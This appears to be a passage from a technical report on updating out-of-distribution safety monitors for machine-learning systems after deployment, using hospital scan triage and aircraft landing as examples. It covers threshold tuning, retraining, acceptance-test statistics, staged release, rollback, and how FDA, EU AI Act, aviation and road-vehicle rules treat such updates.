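The error is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, so an error of 1 makes the next ranges wider and the monitor more cautious. With a target and starting rate of 10% and γ = 0.05, the average error rate after 1,000 predictions is within 1.9 percentage points of the target, no matter how the inputs change. But this is an average over time, so many of the errors could still occur during a single landing. The method also assumes perfect knowledge of the vehicle's state and of obstacles, which a camera in OOD conditions can't provide.

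### A hospital where experts already read the flagged scans

Suppose a hospital's triage system receives 1,000 scans a day, 50 of them novel cases. Collecting the labels takes two days for the betting test and 14 for the tuned margin, but still almost a year for the proven margin. Doctors have to read every scan in the meantime, which adds little work if the hospital starts collecting labels while they are still reading every scan.

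The next table assumes bell curves centred on 4 for ordinary scans and 2 for novel ones. In the last row, retraining has moved the centres three standard deviations apart. The figures for the updated monitors include random checks of 5% of accepted scans but not safety margins.

| Monitor | Novel cases missed per day | Scans read per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold at 95% acceptance | 18 | 79 |
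| Threshold adjusted to a 5% miss rate | 2.5 | 421 |
| Retrained score, 5% miss rate | 2.5 | 174 |

Moving the threshold takes about 22 extra readings for each additional case caught, and retraining reduces this to about six. This favours runtime updating, especially with retraining, because the labels come mostly from work the doctors already do.

The choice depends on how many scans a day are novel, how many scans doctors can read a day, and what share of future novel cases resemble those in the hospital's archive. If only one scan a day were novel, collecting the labels for the tuned margin would take almost two years. If doctors could read only 200 scans a day, moving the threshold alone would overload them, but retraining would not. If nearly all future novel cases resemble archived ones, designers could use the archive to set the stricter threshold or train the better score before deployment,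 and runtime updating would add little until the cases changed.

### Collecting at runtime and retraining offline

A team can also collect labels during deployment, retrain the monitor off the device, and release a new version only after testing it. The Sangfor guardrail works roughly this way. The monitor on the device stays fixed between releases, so the team can repeat its tests and return to an earlier version.

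A monitor updated after deployment keeps missing hazards until the update arrives, and this delay matters most for common hazards. Suppose the monitor misses 80% of cases of a new disease and needs 20 confirmed cases to learn it. Doctors confirm the flagged cases and find a few more by randomly checking 5% of accepted scans. With monthly releases and five days of testing, the new version arrives on average 20 days after doctors confirm the 20th case.

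| New cases per day | Days to confirm 20 | Cases missed with an immediate update | Cases missed with monthly releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 67 | 99 |
| 20 | 4 | 67 | 387 |

For the rarer disease, most of the delay comes from waiting for labels, so monthly releases increase misses by less than 50%. For the more common disease, they increase misses almost sixfold. A hospital could use monthly releases by default and make an emergency release when confirmed cases rise quickly.

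### A fixed monitor beside an adaptive one

When a fixed and an adaptive monitor run side by side and either can raise an alarm, as suggested earlier, the pair misses an OOD input only if both monitors miss it. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between their misses is r, then

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose the fixed monitor misses 20% and the adaptive one 10%, and each wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs:

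| How the errors overlap | Miss rate of the pair | False-alarm rate of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same input | 0% | 10% |
| Independent | 2% | 9.75% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 8% | 7.4% |
| As much as possible | 10% | 5% |

When the two monitors' errors overlap completely, the pair does no better than the adaptive monitor alone. The degree of overlap can differ between misses and false alarms, so in the worst case both rates are 10%.

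Even a weak correlation between two monitors' errors can substantially increase the number of scans both miss. In the earlier example of 1,000 OOD scans, the old monitor missed 80, the new one missed 50, and both missed 20. The correlation was only 0.27, but independent errors would have produced about four shared misses. Corso and colleagues note that combinations work best when the members' errors are independent, and that deep-learning systems often lack this property. An adaptive monitor that starts as a copy of the fixed one, or uses the same features, is likely to miss the same kinds of inputs.

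In the landing study, combining different types of monitor gave nearly the sum of their separate safety gains, but it also made the system less available. A fairer test holds the false-alarm rate constant, as De la Jara and colleagues did. They combined a detector with additional scores, rejected an input if any score was unusually low, and kept the acceptance rate at 95%. The original detector missed 42.6% of out-of-distribution inputs. Adding two scores that captured information it ignored cut this to 30.5%, but adding random noise raised it to 54.1%. When false alarms must stay within a limit, adding a monitor that contributes no new information therefore makes the system worse.

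Pairing a fixed monitor with an adaptive one keeps all the fixed monitor's false alarms as well as its detections. If a new scanner makes the fixed monitor flag 30% of ordinary scans, the adaptive monitor can't cancel those alarms, and the hospital will need a new fixed monitor.

### Letting the threshold move within limits

The simplest compromise is to keep the scoring function fixed and let the threshold move only within a range the team has tested. In the hospital example, the range could run from 2.36, which flags 5% of ordinary scans, to 3.64, which flags 36%. The lower limit prevents wrong labels from making the monitor more permissive than its first version, and the upper limit keeps false alarms from taking up too much of the doctors' time. This approach requires almost no extra computing on the device.

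For the earlier disease with scores centred on 3, the threshold would have to be about 4.6 to meet the target of missing only 5% of cases. The system would stop at its upper limit of 3.64 and miss 26%, compared with 74% at 2.36. It should therefore alert the team when it reaches the upper limit, because the hospital then needs either more doctors' time or a better score. A retrained score would also need a new range.

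## How can an updated monitor be tested and approved?

Tests of an old monitor don't show what a new version will miss, so each version needs its own evidence before anyone relies on it. A release procedure could run as follows:

1. Freeze the candidate. Save its scoring function, threshold, reference data and code, and allow no further changes.
2. Test it on a retained set of old hazards.
3. Test it on fresh labels that played no part in training.
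4. Run it silently beside the current monitor.
5. Release it in stages.
6. Log the version behind each decision.
7. Keep a way back to the previous version.

If the candidate fails a test, the team changes it and starts again at step 1. Ferreira and colleagues note that engineers keep safety monitors simple to make them highly reliable. This is a reason to keep the retraining code off the device and install only the frozen, retrained monitor.

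The US Food and Drug Administration recommends many of these steps for medical devices that use machine learning. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) advises manufacturers to keep test data away from the people who develop the model, and to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Comparing with the original guards against small losses adding up over successive updates.

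### Old hazards and fresh cases

The retained set holds confirmed examples of every known hazard, including cases that earlier versions missed. The team lists each case that the current monitor catches but the candidate misses, and looks for a pattern before going further. The candidate's miss rate on this set isn't an estimate of its miss rate in use, because the team chose the cases and may have trained the candidate on some of them.

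Fresh labels can provide that estimate if they come from a random sample of inputs. The labels from normal operation aren't a random sample, because doctors read every flagged scan but only a few of the accepted ones. The hospital can correct for this with the inverse-probability weights described earlier, or have doctors read a random share of all scans, whether or not the current monitor flags them. At 1,000 scans a day with 1% OOD, reading a random 20% for 30 days yields about 60 OOD cases.

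### How many cases an acceptance test needs

Suppose the candidate catches all n OOD cases in the sample. If its true miss rate were m and the cases were independent, the chance of this result would be (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no misses, 60 cases support a limit of 5%, and 3,000 cases support a limit of 0.1%. (The 45 cases used earlier for a 5% limit give only 90% confidence.) If 1% of scans are OOD, finding 3,000 cases requires reading about 300,000 randomly chosen scans.

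A test that allows no misses also rejects many good monitors. Allowing a few misses means fewer good monitors are rejected, but the test needs more cases. Each test in the table gives a monitor with a true miss rate of 5% at most a 5% chance of passing.

| OOD cases | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 2% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% | 76% |
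| 124 | 2 | 55% | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 63% | 93% |

The team has to choose a row before it sees any results. If it starts with 59 cases, finds one miss and then adds 34 more, it gives the monitor two chances to pass, and the 5% no longer holds.

Sixty scans from 12 patients don't count as 60 independent cases. The result also applies only to the mixture of hazards in the sample. If 50 of the 60 cases are strokes, the test provides little evidence about the other diseases. Establishing a separate 5% limit for each of six diseases would take about 60 cases of each.

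If the scoring function is fixed, the team doesn't need to retest the monitor after every automatic threshold change. Raising the threshold never increases the number of missed out-of-distribution inputs, so a test for misses at the lowest permitted threshold covers all higher ones. The team can test for false alarms at the highest permitted threshold, and that result covers the rest of the range. The continuous confidence margins described earlier are instead used to choose a threshold within that range as labels arrive.

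### Why the same cases can't approve version after version

The 3/n rule assumes that the team chose the candidate without knowing how it would perform on the test cases. Suppose version 1 misses 3 of 60 cases. The developers look at the three missed scans, add similar ones to the training data and produce version 2, which misses none. The formula gives version 2 an upper bound of 4.9% on its miss rate, but it may miss nearly as many new patients as version 1 did, because the developers corrected only the errors they could see.

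The chance of a wrong approval also grows with the number of attempts, even if nobody looks at the cases, so a team can limit the number in advance. Suppose it allows ten attempts and stops at the first pass. Dividing the 5% error equally gives each attempt 0.5%, so a version has to catch all of 104 cases instead of 59. This division works because, after each failed attempt, the team learns only that it failed. Once a version passes, the cases can join the retained set of old hazards, and the next update needs new cases.

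### Silent running and staged release

In a silent run, the updated monitor scores live inputs but its decisions have no effect. This tests the complete system on the hardware that will run it, which can reveal faults that a test on stored scans would miss.

Doctors already read every scan that the current monitor flags, so the hospital needs no extra readings to learn which of the scans the candidate monitor would newly accept are OOD. Doctors do have to read the additional scans that only the candidate flags. They read only a random sample of the scans that both monitors accept, so agreement between the monitors isn't evidence that either is right.

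After the silent run, the hospital could act on the candidate monitor's flags for 5% of scans, then 25%, then all of them. At 1,000 scans a day, the first stage would cover 50. A monitor that normally flags 5% of ordinary scans would raise two or three false alarms a day among these. If a software fault made it flag 30%, there would be about 15, and the staff would probably notice on the first day.

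The early stages are much worse at revealing misses. If 1% of scans are OOD, the first stage includes about 15 OOD scans a month. A monitor that misses 20% of OOD scans would miss about three of these, and one that misses 5% would miss about one. That difference is too small to detect reliably. Staged release therefore limits the harm from an obvious fault but can't replace the acceptance test. For extra protection, doctors can keep reading every scan the old monitor would have flagged until the last stage is complete.

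### Logs and the way back

For each input, the log should record the score, the decision, the threshold and the versions of the monitor and the classifier. If the threshold can change after every label, the version numbers alone don't identify which threshold was used. The log should also record the probability that the system would send the input for review, because later estimates of the miss rate depend on it.

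If a faulty version ran for 12 days at 1,000 scans a day, the hospital can use the log to find the 12,000 affected scans and rescore them with the restored monitor. If that monitor flags 5%, doctors have to reread about 600. The FDA's guidance includes similar questions for manufacturers about how users will see version information when they review a result, whether earlier patients' data will go through the updated model, and whether there is a plan for returning devices to a previous version.

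The team should decide in advance what will trigger a return to the old version, such as a false-alarm rate above 10% for two days or a confirmed miss of a hazard that the old version caught reliably. But going back isn't always safe. If the hospital updated its monitor to catch a new disease, the old version will miss that disease again, so doctors may need to read more scans until a corrected version is ready. If wrong labels caused the fault, the team also has to remove them from the training data, or the next version will learn the same mistake.

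### What the FDA wants described in advance

A manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review such changes in advance, as part of the device's original application or a later one. The manufacturer can then make them without applying again, provided it follows the plan. The plan has three parts:

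- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it will happen, whether people or software will carry it out, and whether every device will receive the same version.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release, and sets the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all the changes together.

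The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It will consider plans in which software makes changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers define the boundaries of those changes. The tested threshold range described above would be one such boundary. If a change doesn't meet its pass marks and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and not make the change.

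In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it to reduce false alarms while keeping its detection rate within a set margin of the original device's. Because the plan describes this change and the manufacturer follows the protocol, the manufacturer does not need to submit a new application. If the retrained software can also predict instability before it starts, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this, it has to apply again.

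In another example, a manufacturer's plan covers retraining software that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in the protocol. That change requires a new application. By analogy, if a manufacturer promised to test its monitor on biopsy results and the biopsies were taking too long, it couldn't switch to doctors' readings without a new application.

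In the third example, software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays is updated to recognise a collapsed lung as well. It does both equally accurately, but the plan didn't include the new function, so the manufacturer has to apply again. Including it might not have helped, because the FDA requires changes under a plan to stay within the device's intended use and generally within the conditions it is authorised for.

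If a monitor learns separately at each hospital, each hospital will have its own version, and a test on pooled cases wouldn't show that every version is safe. The FDA allows local changes if the plan explains what local conditions justify them. But collecting sixty fresh OOD cases at each hospital could take years where such cases are rare.

The guidance also includes a question for manufacturers about whether mistakes in the reference answers are independent of the device's mistakes or tend to occur on the same cases. This question covers the error described earlier, in which doctors overlook the same subtle scans as the monitor.

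The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorised plan can have legal consequences, including seizure of the device. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three-part structure. Most makers of AI-enabled devices didn't use change control plans between 2023 and 2025, according to research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Regulators elsewhere may adopt something similar, since an international forum of device regulators has posted its own guidance on plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

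### Changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in products that need an outside assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component to one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A monitor that sends unfamiliar scans to a doctor appears to meet this definition, although the law doesn't mention OOD monitors.

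A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider, usually the manufacturer, did not plan for in the first assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation. This exemption works much like the FDA's plan, and would probably cover a threshold that moves within a documented range.

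Providers of such systems must also reduce the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A monitor that learns only from the inputs it flags has this kind of loop, because its decisions determine which labels it receives. The Act's wording is open to interpretation on whether it covers this case, but random checks of accepted inputs would be a sensible precaution either way. They would also supply data for post-market monitoring, which the Act requires providers to carry out by collecting and analysing evidence of a system's performance throughout its life.

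Most of these obligations don't apply yet. The 2026 regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| High-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as some biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

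The rest of the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the amended article, doesn't list post-market monitoring among the postponed sections. But the rules that define high-risk systems are postponed, so the monitoring duty probably has little practical effect until they apply. The European Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Existing medical device law applies in the meantime.

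The postponement may also give some manufacturers a reason not to update a poor monitor. A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling units of the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Retraining the scoring function could count as a significant change, while threshold movements that were part of the original design probably wouldn't.

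### Aircraft and road vehicles

The AI Act's requirements apply to aviation indirectly, because the European Commission must take them into account when it adopts aviation legislation. The 2026 regulation moved machinery, which includes many robot arms, to a similar arrangement.

A 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives guidance only for models that learn before approval and then stay fixed. A landing monitor that adjusted its own threshold in flight would therefore have no clear route to approval under that paper. If engineers retrained the monitor on the ground, that would change the aircraft's design, and EASA would have to approve the change if it affected safety. EASA has since begun work on formal rules, which could treat learning in operation differently.

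ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a specification for the safety of AI components in road vehicles. It covers measures during development and operation, but it is voluntary and doesn't replace legal approval. Manufacturers use it to build a safety argument supported by evidence about the component. Since that evidence comes from a particular version, a retrained monitor would probably need new tests and a revised argument.

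UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and many countries outside it apply, requires manufacturers to check whether a software update affects a system that the authorities have approved. If an update fails or stops partway, the vehicle must restore the previous version or enter a safe state. That requirement wouldn't apply to an updated monitor that installs correctly but misses more pedestrians.

### Three updates under each set of rules

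The table shows how these rules would apply to a moving threshold, a retrained scoring function and a new class that the monitored model learns to recognise. Every entry is an inference, although the FDA's alarm and collapsed-lung examples are similar to two of them. The AI Act column assumes a high-risk system to which the postponed requirements already apply.

| Update | FDA | EU AI Act | Aviation, under EASA's 2024 paper | Road vehicles |
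|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic threshold change | Possible under a plan that sets its limits | Probably not a substantial modification if documented in advance | Outside the paper's scope if it happens in operation | Safety argument should cover the whole permitted range |
| Retrained score | Possible under a plan with a fixed test | Depends on whether the provider planned it and whether it affects compliance | A new version to approve as a design change | New evidence, and approval if it affects an approved system |
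| New class | Probably a new application | Probably a substantial modification if it alters the intended purpose | A design change that affects the model and the monitor | New evidence for both the model and the monitor |

The third row depends on whether the hospital updates the monitor or the classifier. If it only trains the monitor to flag strokes more reliably, doctors still make the diagnosis and the update counts as a retrained score. If it trains the classifier to diagnose strokes, the device has a new medical function. The manufacturer then has to test the diagnosis and, for the reasons given earlier, estimate the monitor's miss rate again.
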